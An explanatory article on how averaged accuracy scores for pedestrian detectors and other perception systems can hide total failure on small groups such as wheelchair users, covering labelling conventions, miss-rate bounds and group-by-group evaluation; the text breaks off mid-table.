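# How High Average Accuracy Hides Failures on Particular Groups in Machine Perception

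## How perception systems are built and scored

A perception system is software that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into statements about what is present and where. Cars use it to find pedestrians, police forces to match faces, and hospitals to help read scans. Developers usually report its quality as a single score, averaged over a large collection of test images. That score can be very high even if the system repeatedly fails on one kind of person.

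A hypothetical pedestrian detector could miss every wheelchair user and still have a reported accuracy of 99.99 percent, provided wheelchair users make up no more than one in ten thousand of the people in the test. What a regulator, or someone about to cross the road in a wheelchair, can conclude from the average depends on how detectors work and which people are counted in the score.

### From an image to boxes

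A detector is a perception system that marks each object it finds with a box, a category and a confidence score. It uses a neural network, a long chain of calculations, to turn an image's pixels into a map of visual features and compute boxes from that map. Older detectors work in two stages. One part of the network proposes regions that might hold an object, and another classifies and refines each proposal. One-stage detectors skip the proposals. The best-known family of these, YOLO ("you only look once"), divides the image into a grid and computes box positions, confidence scores and category probabilities for every cell in a single pass. In the original design, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, each cell has only one set of category probabilities, so it can report at most one kind of object. A box gets a high final score only if the network rates it as very likely to contain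 an object and to fit that object well.

Most detectors produce several overlapping boxes for the same person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. When two people are close together, such as a wheelchair user and the person pushing the chair, this step can delete the correct box for one of them. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a move towards "end-to-end" detectors, which learn to give one box per object and so depend less on the clean-up step.

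### The confidence threshold

Suppose the network returns four boxes labelled "person", with scores of 0.97, 0.62, 0.31 and 0.04. Some may contain people, and others a signpost or a shadow. The rest of the vehicle's software receives only the boxes that score above a cut-off called the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the vehicle acts on the first two boxes and ignores the other two. If the box at 0.31 contained a real person, the detector has missed that person, and the miss counts the same as if the network had produced no box at all.

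The best threshold for accepting a detection depends on how harmful each kind of error is. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) formally states that a detector should accept a box when the probability that it is right, divided by the probability that it is wrong, is at least the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the vehicle should act on any box with at least a 1 percent chance of being a person. The paper focuses on distance, because the same score can mean different things for near and far objects. When it does, no single threshold is best for both. The same reasoning applies to groups of people, but it is harder to act on because a vehicle can measure how far away something is, while it has no separate instrument to identify a wheelchair user before the detector runs.

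Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, choose the threshold by a safety criterion. They define a foreground of clearly visible people within 22 metres. An automatic emergency brake needs roughly that distance at 30 kilometres per hour: 12 metres to brake on a slippery road, 4 metres travelled while the computer processes the image, and 6 metres for the car's length and a margin. They then find the threshold at which the detector misses the fewest foreground people, and count the false alarms it produces at that threshold.

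A threshold chosen this way depends on the images used to choose it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a threshold tuned once on ordinary images does not guarantee any particular miss rate in fog or similarly changed conditions.

### Labelled images and the test set

Detectors learn from images in which annotators have drawn a box around each object and assigned it a category. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes resemble the annotators'. The network learns what "person" means only from these labels. If annotators leave some people unmarked, ordinary training treats those people as background and pushes the network to ignore them.

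Testing a network on its training images would reward it for memorising them, so developers hold some images back. The test set consists of labelled images used only for scoring. Developers use another portion, the validation set, to choose settings such as the threshold. *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017), a widely used pedestrian benchmark, divides its 5,000 street images into 2,975 from 18 cities for training, 500 from 3 cities for validation, and the remainder, from 6 more cities, for testing. The benchmark's operators keep the test labels private and score submissions on a server.

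Testing a system on images held out from training guards well against memorising, but it does little about gaps in the collection as a whole. The same project gathers the training and test images and labels them by the same rules, so the kinds of people whom the photographers rarely met, or whom the rules leave out, tend to be missing from both sets.

### Counting hits and misses

A program scores a detector by comparing the detector's boxes with the annotators' boxes. The boxes rarely agree to the pixel, so the program needs a rule for when two boxes match. The usual rule uses intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

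- Shifted 10 pixels sideways, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 together. The overlap is 0.60.
- Shifted 20 pixels, they share 2,000 and cover 6,000. The overlap is 0.33.

With the common requirement of at least 0.5, the box shifted by 10 pixels counts as a hit. The box shifted by 20 pixels counts as two errors, a false alarm where the box is and a miss where the person is. Whether this requirement is too strict depends on what the vehicle does with the box. Fraunhofer IKS's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* notes that a rough position may be enough if the system only needs to know that a pedestrian is there.

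The matching gives four measures. A false alarm is a box that matches nobody. Recall is the fraction of people present that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the fraction it fails to find. Precision is the fraction of boxes that match a real person. The table shows these measures for an invented test set of 100 images showing 200 people, scored at a strict threshold and a lenient one.

| Measure | Strict: 190 boxes, 180 of them right | Lenient: 300 boxes, 190 of them right |
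|---|---|---|
| Recall | 180 / 200 = 90% | 190 / 200 = 95% |
| Miss rate | 20 / 200 = 10% | 10 / 200 = 5% |
| Precision | 180 / 190 = 94.7% | 190 / 300 = 63.3% |
| False alarms per image | 10 / 100 = 0.1 | 110 / 100 = 1.1 |

Lowering the threshold halves the misses and multiplies the false alarms by eleven. For a vehicle, the miss rate usually matters first, because the practical concern is how many pedestrians remain undetected (*Do Not Forget the Obvious*, 2026). But a car that brakes every few seconds for something that isn't there is undrivable, and could be dangerous to anyone behind it.

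None of the four measures is "accuracy" in the everyday sense of right answers divided by all answers. That fraction can't be calculated for a detector, because nobody can count the empty patches of street where it correctly drew no box. The 99.99 percent in the illustration is therefore most naturally read as recall, meaning that the detector finds 9,999 of every 10,000 people in the test set.

Researchers usually compare detectors by average precision (AP), which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds as a number from 0 to 100, so the score doesn't depend on one threshold. The scoring program sorts the boxes from most to least confident and plots precision against recall as it goes down the list. AP is the area under that curve. For example, if an image shows four people and a detector draws five boxes that are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right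 and wrong, AP is about 69.

- Precision is 100 percent when the first and the second person are found, 75 percent at the third, and the fourth person never turns up.
- Each person is worth a quarter of the recall axis, so AP = (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4 = 68.75.

The scores are often averaged twice more. The mean over all object categories gives mean average precision, and many benchmarks also average over ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that evaluation sweeps over many thresholds, whereas deployment requires the user to fix one.

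Pedestrian benchmarks use a metric related to AP, the log-average miss rate. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm rates, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. (With two false-alarm rates, miss rates of 20 and 5 percent would give 10 percent.) The main version counts only a "reasonable" subset of people, those at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 percent visible. Feifel and colleagues object that this rule can exclude a person standing directly in front of the vehicle.

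Their objection touches on a feature of all these scores, which give every person counted the same weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector finds five of nine objects and raises no false alarms. Precision is 100 percent and recall is 55.6 percent. One of the four missed objects is a cyclist, but precision and recall would be the same if it were a car.

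### Who counts as a person

A score can only reflect distinctions that the labels contain. Most driving datasets put people into one broad category, "person" or "pedestrian". Waymo's *Perception* page, which documents a large public dataset from the company's vehicles, lists boxes for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. An adult on foot, a child and a man with a white cane are all labeled "pedestrian". If the detector misses the man with the cane, the miss counts toward the total, but the labels don't record that he uses a cane. Neither the published score nor the box labels can therefore show how well the detector did on cane users.

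The situation is often worse for wheelchair users, because the labelling rules can exclude them from the score altogether. *nuScenes* (2020), another widely used driving dataset, began with 23 object classes, and its annotators labelled adults, children, construction workers, police officers and wheelchairs separately. The detection benchmark merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, because a class with few examples gives an unreliable score. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers became "pedestrian". Wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices became "void", so the benchmark score includes neither hits nor misses for them.

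*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines a "person" as someone who would mainly rely on their legs to move. Anyone relying on a device is a "rider", a class that includes wheelchair users, cyclists, people on horses and drivers of convertibles. CityPersons uses the same images but sorts people by posture into pedestrians (walking, running or standing), riders, sitting persons and people in unusual postures. Its pedestrian detection benchmark scores only the first group and ignores both detections and misses of the others. A person seated in a wheelchair is outside the scored group whichever of the other labels an annotator picks, so a detector could miss all of them without lowering its CityPersons score.

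There is no agreed definition of "pedestrian." *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, observes that some benchmarks extend the term to include riders and people who are standing still. ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory*, part of a standard for describing simulated traffic, now discourages listing a wheelchair as a kind of pedestrian and tells users to enter it as a vehicle. Older conventions also spread to newer datasets. *DrivIng* (2026) merged its 12 categories into the nuScenes classes to stay compatible with existing benchmarks.

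Datasets can label pedestrians in more detail. *PMMA* (2026), recorded with volunteers using mobility aids in Montreal, has nine pedestrian categories, five of which involve wheelchairs. These distinguish a person alone in a wheelchair from a person pushing an empty one, and a seated person from a companion behind them. Such datasets are small and specialised, and the large driving datasets contain hardly any disabled people to label.

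### Groups and disaggregated evaluation

A group, or subpopulation, is a subset of people or cases that share a feature, such as using a wheelchair, being a child or wearing reflective clothing. Aggregate accuracy is one score computed over all test cases. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a disaggregated evaluation as one that assesses and reports performance separately for different groups of people. It gives an example with 100 test cases, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong has an aggregate accuracy of 90 percent, but a disaggregated report would show 100 percent for group A and 0 percent for group B.

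A detector's miss rate for a group is the number of group members it misses divided by the number present, as in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025). Suppose 4 of the 200 people in the table above use wheelchairs, and the detector misses all 4 at the strict threshold, among the 20 people it misses in total. The group's miss rate is 100 percent, while the overall miss rate is still 10 percent. Precision is harder to split by group because a false alarm matches no actual person, so it belongs to no group.

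The same vocabulary applies to face recognition and medical image reading, although a "miss" takes a different form in each. Some face systems only detect faces or estimate age or gender. Face recognition systems either check whether two pictures show the same person or search a gallery for a match, and they can fail by rejecting a true match or accepting a false one. In police work, a false match can implicate an innocent person, and *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) argues that reporting errors by demographic group should be a basic part of any assessment in that setting.

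Medical systems may classify a scan as healthy or diseased, or outline a region such as a tumour. Outlines are usually scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is more lenient than the overlap measure, so the box shifted by 10 pixels scores 0.75 instead of 0.60. *DuetMoE* (2026) computes such scores over the full test set and for each subgroup, and reports the lowest subgroup score separately. It also reports the average of the worst tenth of cases within a subgroup, since a group's average can hide badly served patients just as the overall average can.

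## What the arithmetic of averages allows

A detector's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates on separate groups, weighted by each group's share of the people in the test. Suppose a test includes 900 adults and 100 children, and the detector misses 18 of the adults (2 percent) and 30 of the children (30 percent). It has missed 48 of 1,000 people, or 4.8 percent. The weighted average gives the same result, since 0.9 × 2 percent + 0.1 × 30 percent = 1.8 percent + 3 percent = 4.8 percent.

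Write s for a group's share, m for its miss rate and M for the overall miss rate. If k groups cover everyone in the test without overlapping, then

M = s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₖmₖ

In a test of N people, a group with share s has s × N members, and the detector misses s × m × N of them. Adding up the groups and dividing by N gives the formula. None of the terms can be negative, so no single term can be larger than the total. For every group, s × m is therefore at most M, and dividing by s gives an upper bound on the group's miss rate:

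m ≤ M / s

In the example, the children's miss rate could have been at most 4.8 / 0.1 = 48 percent, and it would have been that high only if the detector had found every adult.

The bound also works for groups that overlap, because each group's bound only requires dividing the test set into that group and everyone else. A child in a wheelchair can count towards both the bound for children and the bound for wheelchair users. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, use the same relation when they define a group's risk as its part of the expected loss divided by its probability. The loss in that paper can be any number between 0 and 1, so the bound covers graded errors, such as a badly placed bounding box, as well as outright misses.

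The overall miss rate rarely gives a useful lower bound on a group's miss rate. The group's rate can be zero unless the detector misses more people in total than there are outside the group, which doesn't happen when the group is small and the detector is decent.

The formula holds for the miss rate at a fixed confidence threshold, but not for average precision, which depends on false alarms and on how the boxes for all groups rank in a single list.

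### Eighty people in a million

The test set for the hypothetical detector with 99.99 percent accuracy contains 1,000,000 pedestrians, of whom 80 use wheelchairs. The detector misses all 80 wheelchair users and 20 other pedestrians.

| | People | Misses | Miss rate | Part of the overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 80 | 80 | 100% | 0.008% |
| Everyone else | 999,920 | 20 | 0.002% | 0.002% |
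| All pedestrians | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The detector finds 999,900 people out of a million, or 99.99 percent, and misses the other 0.01 percent. Wheelchair users are 0.008 percent of the million, so the upper bound on their miss rate is 0.01 / 0.008, or 125 percent. Since no miss rate can exceed 100 percent, the detector could miss every wheelchair user and still have the same average.

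If the detector found all 80, recall would rise from 99.99 to 99.998 percent, so anyone working to improve the overall score has little reason to fix this problem first. Similarly, training usually minimises average error, so it tends to favour large groups.

A detector would also score 99.99 percent if it found all 80 wheelchair users and missed 100 other people, or if it missed 8 wheelchair users and 92 others. The average alone can't show which of these a given detector resembles, or whether any real system behaves like the one in the illustration. That requires counting the misses among wheelchair users separately, in a test that includes enough of them to estimate their miss rate reliably.

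### How common the group has to be

If a detector misses every member of a group, the group's miss rate m is 1, so its share of the people in the test can be no larger than the overall miss rate M. At 99.99 percent recall, a detector can miss everyone in a group only if the group makes up at most 1 in 10,000 of the people in the test. The table gives the highest miss rate a group can have at several shares and overall scores.

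| Group's share of the test | Recall 99.99% | Recall 99.9% | Recall 99% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By common estimates, about 1 percent of the world's population uses a wheelchair. At that share, a detector with 99.99 percent recall could miss at most 1 percent of wheelchair users. A true recall of 99.99 percent on a representative sample of pedestrians would therefore be fairly good evidence that the detector finds wheelchair users. With 99 percent recall, however, it could miss all of them.

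The 1 percent figure counts everyone who needs a wheelchair, including people who don't have one. According to the World Health Organization's *Wheelchair provision guidelines* (2023), at least 80 million people, or 1 percent of the world's population, are likely to require a wheelchair, and between 65 and 95 percent of those who need one don't have access to one. By these figures, between 0.05 and 0.35 percent of the population has a wheelchair. The highest possible miss rate for this group at 99.99 percent recall is then between about 3 and 20 percent, which is a much weaker guarantee but still far from total failure.

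Wheelchair users' share of the people on the street can also differ from their share of the population. Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026), in *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers*, estimate very roughly that wheelchair users are 1 percent of the people in Dutch traffic, based on about 100,000 mobility aids in daily use and 11.5 million daily traffic participants. That total includes drivers and cyclists, so the estimate isn't quite the share among pedestrians. The studies they review also describe wheelchair users taking longer routes to avoid crowds, rush hour and bad weather. Test images that a car records on busy streets at busy times may therefore include a smaller share of wheelchair users than the city's population does.

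The illustration therefore depends on a test set in which wheelchair users are much rarer than in the population, or one that leaves them out. Its 80 wheelchair users in a million people make up 0.008 percent, less than a hundredth of the 1 percent figure. If the same detector were used in a town where 1 percent of pedestrians use wheelchairs, it would still miss all of them and 0.002 percent of everyone else. Its recall would be about 99.0 percent, so it would miss people at roughly a hundred times the rate measured in the test.

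Even a representative test gives the guarantee only for wheelchair users as a whole. WHO's definition of a wheelchair covers manual and powered chairs, tricycles and scooters, which look quite different to a camera. Suppose one in a hundred wheelchair users has a reclining chair. Then people with reclining chairs are 1 in 10,000 pedestrians, and a detector with 99.99 percent recall could miss all of them while finding every other wheelchair user.

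### Rare in the data, or absent from the score

*NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the label statistics of the nuScenes driving dataset, lists 503 boxes for wheelchair users and 208,240 for adults on foot. Wheelchair users account for about 0.23 percent of the 222,164 boxes in the pedestrian categories. If a benchmark scored those boxes together, a detector with 99.99 percent recall would miss about 22 of them. Even if all 22 were wheelchair users, it would miss only 4.4 percent of that group. A detector that missed every wheelchair user could still score as high as 99.77 percent.

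The 503 boxes may come from a few dozen people or fewer. Annotators labelled two frames per second (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*), and each scene lasts 20 seconds, so one person who stays in view can account for about 40 boxes.

The actual nuScenes benchmark leaves wheelchair boxes out of the score, so wheelchair users' share of the scored cases is zero and M / s is undefined. The score is then compatible with any miss rate among them. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) labels wheelchair users as riders, as Cityscapes does, but it also records the wheelchair as the vehicle type, so researchers can still score this group separately.

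A benchmark's designers can also choose the weights. Mean average precision over object classes gives each class the same weight, however many boxes it has. *nuScenes* reports that PointPillars, a detector that works from laser scans, scored 68.4 on cars, 59.7 on pedestrians and only 1.1 on bicycles, with a mean of 30.5 over the ten classes. Weighted by the box counts in the data card, the mean would have been about 52, because cars are so common. Compared with a perfect bicycle score, the near-total failure on bicycles lowers the class mean by about ten points, but would lower the weighted mean by only about one. Failing on wheelchair users would have had a similarly visible effect on the class mean if they had been an eleventh class, but this remedy only works for groups that somebody has already labelled.

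### Accuracy over empty regions

A detector can also reach 99.99 percent accuracy without finding anyone, if accuracy means right answers divided by all answers. A developer can calculate this by dividing each image into a fixed grid and recording whether each region contains a person.

Suppose the grid has 100 rows and 100 columns, and one of the 10,000 regions contains a pedestrian. A program that labels every region "no person" labels 9,999 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 99.99 percent. A detector that finds the pedestrian but raises two false alarms labels 9,998 correctly, so it scores lower, at 99.98 percent.

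The bound explains this case too. Regions with people in them make up 1 in 10,000 of the total, a share just small enough that a system could miss everyone on the street and still be right about 99.99 percent of regions. A buyer who reads that a system is 99.99 percent accurate would need to ask whether that is a percentage of people or of regions.

### Ten frames of the same person

A vehicle's camera records a pedestrian in many frames. The nuScenes cameras record 12 frames per second, so a car at 30 kilometres per hour covers about 0.7 metres between frames. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds them in the next delays detection by only that distance, but ten misses in a row delay it by about 7 metres, or about 0.8 seconds. The harm a miss rate does therefore depends on whether the detector repeatedly misses the same person.

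Two hypothetical detectors each miss 10 percent of appearances. The first misses at random, independently in each frame. The second has a systematic miss, which is a failure that recurs whenever the same kind of case appears. It misses everyone in one group, a tenth of all people, in every frame, and always finds everyone else. The table shows the expected results when each detector sees 1,000 people for ten frames.

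| | Random misses | Systematic misses |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 10,000 appearances | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People it misses in at least one frame | about 651 | 100 |
| People it misses in all ten frames | almost certainly none | 100 |

If misses are independent, the chance of missing one person ten times in a row is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. The random detector misses far more people at least once, but it finds each of them within a few frames. The systematic detector never finds its 100 people, and a faster camera wouldn't help, because it would miss them in every extra frame too.

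Real detectors fall between these extremes. Consecutive frames look much alike, so even a miss with a passing cause, such as glare or a parked van, tends to last for several frames. A detector can also have a systematic weakness on some people without missing them in every frame. Suppose 1 percent of people are hard to detect, and the detector misses them in 90 percent of frames and everyone else in about 9.2 percent. The overall miss rate is still 10 percent. But the chance of missing a hard case in all ten frames is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35 percent, so the detector would miss about 35 people in every 10,000 throughout, nearly all of them from the hard 1 percent.

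Some tracking benchmarks measure the longest time for which a system loses an object it should be following. Fong and colleagues describe one such metric, longest gap duration in nuScenes, and consider missing an object for several seconds less acceptable than losing it briefly many times. If the system never finds a person, the gap lasts as long as that person is in view. But if the benchmark averages the gaps over everyone, a small group's long gaps will barely change the result.

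### Consistency in a measured test

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the difference between single-try accuracy and consistency in language models. It introduces 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times and used the answers to calculate two kinds of score. The ordinary score is the chance of a right answer on a single try. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 right answers out of 16.

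The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try. Under the strict rule they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The strict rule also turned small gaps between models into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind under the strict rule.

A family counts as passed only if all 16 answers are correct, so the pass rate will be lower than the accuracy on a single try. How much lower depends on how the errors are spread. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent right on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed about 70 percent of the families, since 0.978 to the sixteenth power is 0.70. It passed 92.4 percent because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. It would be expected to fail all four tries on about 2 percent of the questions, whereas random errors would produce almost no such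 questions. The pedestrian table shows the same pattern, with the systematic detector making mistakes on fewer people but missing those people every time.

Astra is an unusually clear case. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall under the strict rule to questions a model failed all six times, and the other half to questions it sometimes got right. Models from different companies often failed the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Models answered that version wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers across the other three versions combined. In such a case, a second system from another company would be a poor safeguard against the first one's failures.

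The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on everyday questions. The exam also compares questions rather than groups of people, so it gives no miss rate for wheelchair users or any other group.

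## How to measure accuracy group by group

A detector's average accuracy limits how badly it can do on a group, but finding its miss rate for that group requires counting the hits and misses within it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard format for publishing such counts. Barocas and colleagues later set out the decisions involved in this kind of evaluation: its goal, who runs it and when, whether it covers a whole system or one component, whether it takes place in a laboratory or in real use, which groups and other factors it considers, which data, metric and analysis it uses, and how much the evaluator publishes.

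They also distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for gaps, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis fixed in advance and account for everything else that could affect performance. They consider most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

### Choosing the groups

Developers can test a system before its release and examine its parts, but they have an interest in the outcome. Outside evaluators have more credibility and may think of groups that the developers overlooked, but they can usually only feed in images and observe the output. Whoever chooses the groups should do so before seeing any scores, because afterwards they could pick the groups that make the system look best or worst.

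A group can be a social category, such as race, or a visible property, such as skin tone or a bent knee. Visible properties are easier to define by a rule. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* sorts pedestrians by leg position, using joint positions that annotators had already marked. Roughly, a program labels the legs "aligned" if neither knee bends by more than 12 degrees and the legs are close together. The program labelled 194,909 people, far more than the researchers could have sorted by hand, but it can misclassify a knee that bends towards the camera as straight.

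### Checking the labels

When people do the labelling, at least two of them should label the same images independently, so that the evaluator can measure how often they agree. The overall percentage of agreement is misleading for a rare group, for the same reason that average accuracy is. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 of 10,000 pedestrians as wheelchair users, and both mark the same 60. They agree on 9,920 pedestrians, or 99.2 percent, but on only 60 of the 140 whom at least one of them marked, or 43 percent.

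Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who each marked 1 percent of people at random would agree 98.02 percent of the time, because nearly everyone would be unmarked. Kappa divides the observed agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it. Here the observed agreement is 99.2 percent, so kappa is (99.2 − 98.02) / (100 − 98.02), or about 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement.

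Wrong group labels usually make the gap between groups look smaller. If a detector misses 50 percent of wheelchair users and 5 percent of everyone else, and a fifth of the people labelled as wheelchair users are not, the measured miss rate for the group is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 5 = 41 percent. This assumes that annotators err equally often on people the detector finds and people it misses. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises using several annotators from different hospitals or laboratories and documenting any disagreement that remains after discussion.

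### Disability in a photograph

Many disabilities are not visible in a photograph, and a person in a wheelchair may not identify as disabled. Barocas and colleagues warn that inferring group membership from appearance leads to errors and can stigmatise people. One alternative is to label equipment, such as wheelchairs, white canes and walking frames. This suits a camera-based detector, which has only the visible scene to work from. But it narrows the conclusion, because a low miss rate for people with white canes may not hold for blind people with guide dogs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that evaluators use labels people have given themselves, or else clearly mark the labels as perceived.

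Privacy is a separate objection. Few people in any one district use a powered wheelchair, so an image with a place and a date could identify someone even if it doesn't show their face. A labelled collection could also help somebody build a system that singles such people out. Evaluators can recruit paid volunteers who describe themselves and consent, restrict access to the images, and publish only the counts. But recruitment burdens people who are already disadvantaged, and Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many disabled people were unable to record and upload the video or speech samples that researchers wanted. Restricted access also makes it hard for outsiders to check the result.

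Some people may not want the evaluation, and Barocas and colleagues leave open who should decide. The objection is strongest for face recognition, which can threaten people even when it works well. It seems weaker for pedestrian detection, because people crossing the road can't opt out of encountering cars and benefit from being detected. Some methods search for failing groups without any group labels, but someone still has to identify the wheelchair users in the data to confirm that they are one of those groups.

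### One metric and one threshold

The natural metric for a pedestrian detector is each group's miss rate, which also makes differences easier to notice than recall does. Recall of 99.8 percent for one group and 99.6 percent for another looks much the same, although the detector misses people in the second group twice as often. Giving both the difference and the ratio helps, because miss rates of 0.1 and 1 percent differ by only 0.9 percentage points but by a factor of ten.

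The count should include everyone the annotators marked. Barocas and colleagues point out that if an evaluator tests a face identification system only on images in which an earlier program has already found a face, the result leaves out the people whose faces that program never found. The same would happen in a pedestrian test that scored only people the vehicle was already tracking.

The evaluator should then fix one confidence threshold for all groups, preferably the one the vehicle will use. A vehicle can't tell the groups apart in advance, so it couldn't apply a different threshold to each. The size of the gap between groups can depend heavily on the threshold. The table gives results from *Beyond Overall Accuracy* for YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector. The gap is the miss rate for people with aligned legs minus the miss rate for everyone else.

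| Confidence threshold | Overall miss rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every box kept) | 5.5% | 4.6 points |
| 0.25 | 18.9% | 12.1 points |
| 0.50 | 27.5% | 14.8 points |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 15.7 points |

### How many encounters a small group needs

A detector that finds every wheelchair user in a test may still miss some on the street. How many it might miss depends on the number of independent encounters in the test. An encounter is one person entering the car's path once, and a miss is a failure to detect that person in time for the car to stop.

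If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If many evaluators repeated the test on fresh samples, at least 95 percent of them would get a bound at or above the true rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. Because ln(0.05) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups by age and gender.

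| Independent encounters, no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a detector misses fewer than 0.01 percent of wheelchair users takes about 30,000 encounters with wheelchair users and no misses. If the detector misses one, it takes about 47,000. If wheelchair users are 1 percent of pedestrians, a car would have to pass about 3 million pedestrians to meet 30,000 of them, so seeking them out is far more practical. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses exact bounds of this kind to calculate how much data a test of a car's perception system needs.

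The hypothetical test of a million pedestrians included 80 wheelchair users. If the detector had found all 80, the miss rate for wheelchair users could still be as high as 3.7 percent at 95 percent confidence, about 370 times the overall rate of 0.01 percent. With one miss, the upper bound would be 5.8 percent. In fact the detector missed all 80, and the same formula, applied to detections instead of misses, gives a 95 percent lower bound of 96.3 percent on the miss rate. Eighty independent cases are enough to detect a total failure but far too few to establish that detection is nearly perfect.

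A small group can also look better than a large one only because its estimate is imprecise. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for a car's perception system, measured how often the system misperceived a car ahead. The rate was 4.5 percent in 67 crowded frames and 5.2 percent in 1,479 ordinary ones, so crowded scenes seemed slightly easier. But at 99 percent confidence, the upper bound was 11.0 percent for crowded frames and 6.7 percent for ordinary ones. Someone planning for the worst plausible case would therefore treat crowded scenes as more dangerous.

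### Many frames of the same person

Suppose an evaluator films 80 wheelchair users for 40 frames each, and the detector finds them in all 3,200 frames. Dividing 3 by 3,200 gives an upper bound of 0.09 percent on the miss rate. That bound is far too low, because the frames show only 80 people and the detector tends to give the same result across frames of the same person.

Statisticians measure this dependence by the correlation r between the outcomes for two frames of the same person, which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For estimating an average, m frames of one person are worth about m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent encounters. With r = 0.5, 40 frames are worth about two encounters, so the 80 people are worth about 156 encounters and the upper bound is roughly 1.9 percent. With r = 1, each person counts once and the bound returns to 3.7 percent. Systematic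 misses push r towards 1, and a test without any misses cannot be used to estimate r, so it is safer to count people than frames.

If a detector found all 503 wheelchair boxes in nuScenes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6 percent on its miss rate. But if those boxes show 25 different people, and we count people instead of boxes, the bound is 11 percent.

When there are some misses, evaluators can resample whole scenes. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for 6,019 nuScenes frames from 150 scenes. A program draws 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the evaluated frames of each, and recomputes the score. It repeats this 2,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. The method fails when there are no misses, because every redrawn sample also has none and the interval has zero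 width.

Ignoring repeated measurements of the same person can change a conclusion as well as its precision. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 recordings by 105 speakers. Treating the recordings as independent gave strong evidence that race and gender combined to produce errors beyond the separate effect of each. Averaging each speaker's recordings first removed the evidence for a combined effect, but the separate effects remained.

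### Children at night

An intersectional group is defined by two or more features together, such as children at night. A detector can do tolerably on children overall and tolerably at night overall, but still fail on children at night. The table shows an invented test in which this happens, with exact two-sided 95 percent intervals.

| Group | People | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
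| Adults by day | 600 | 12 | 2% | 1–3% |
| Adults at night | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2–7% |
| Children by day | 75 | 3 | 4% | 1–11% |
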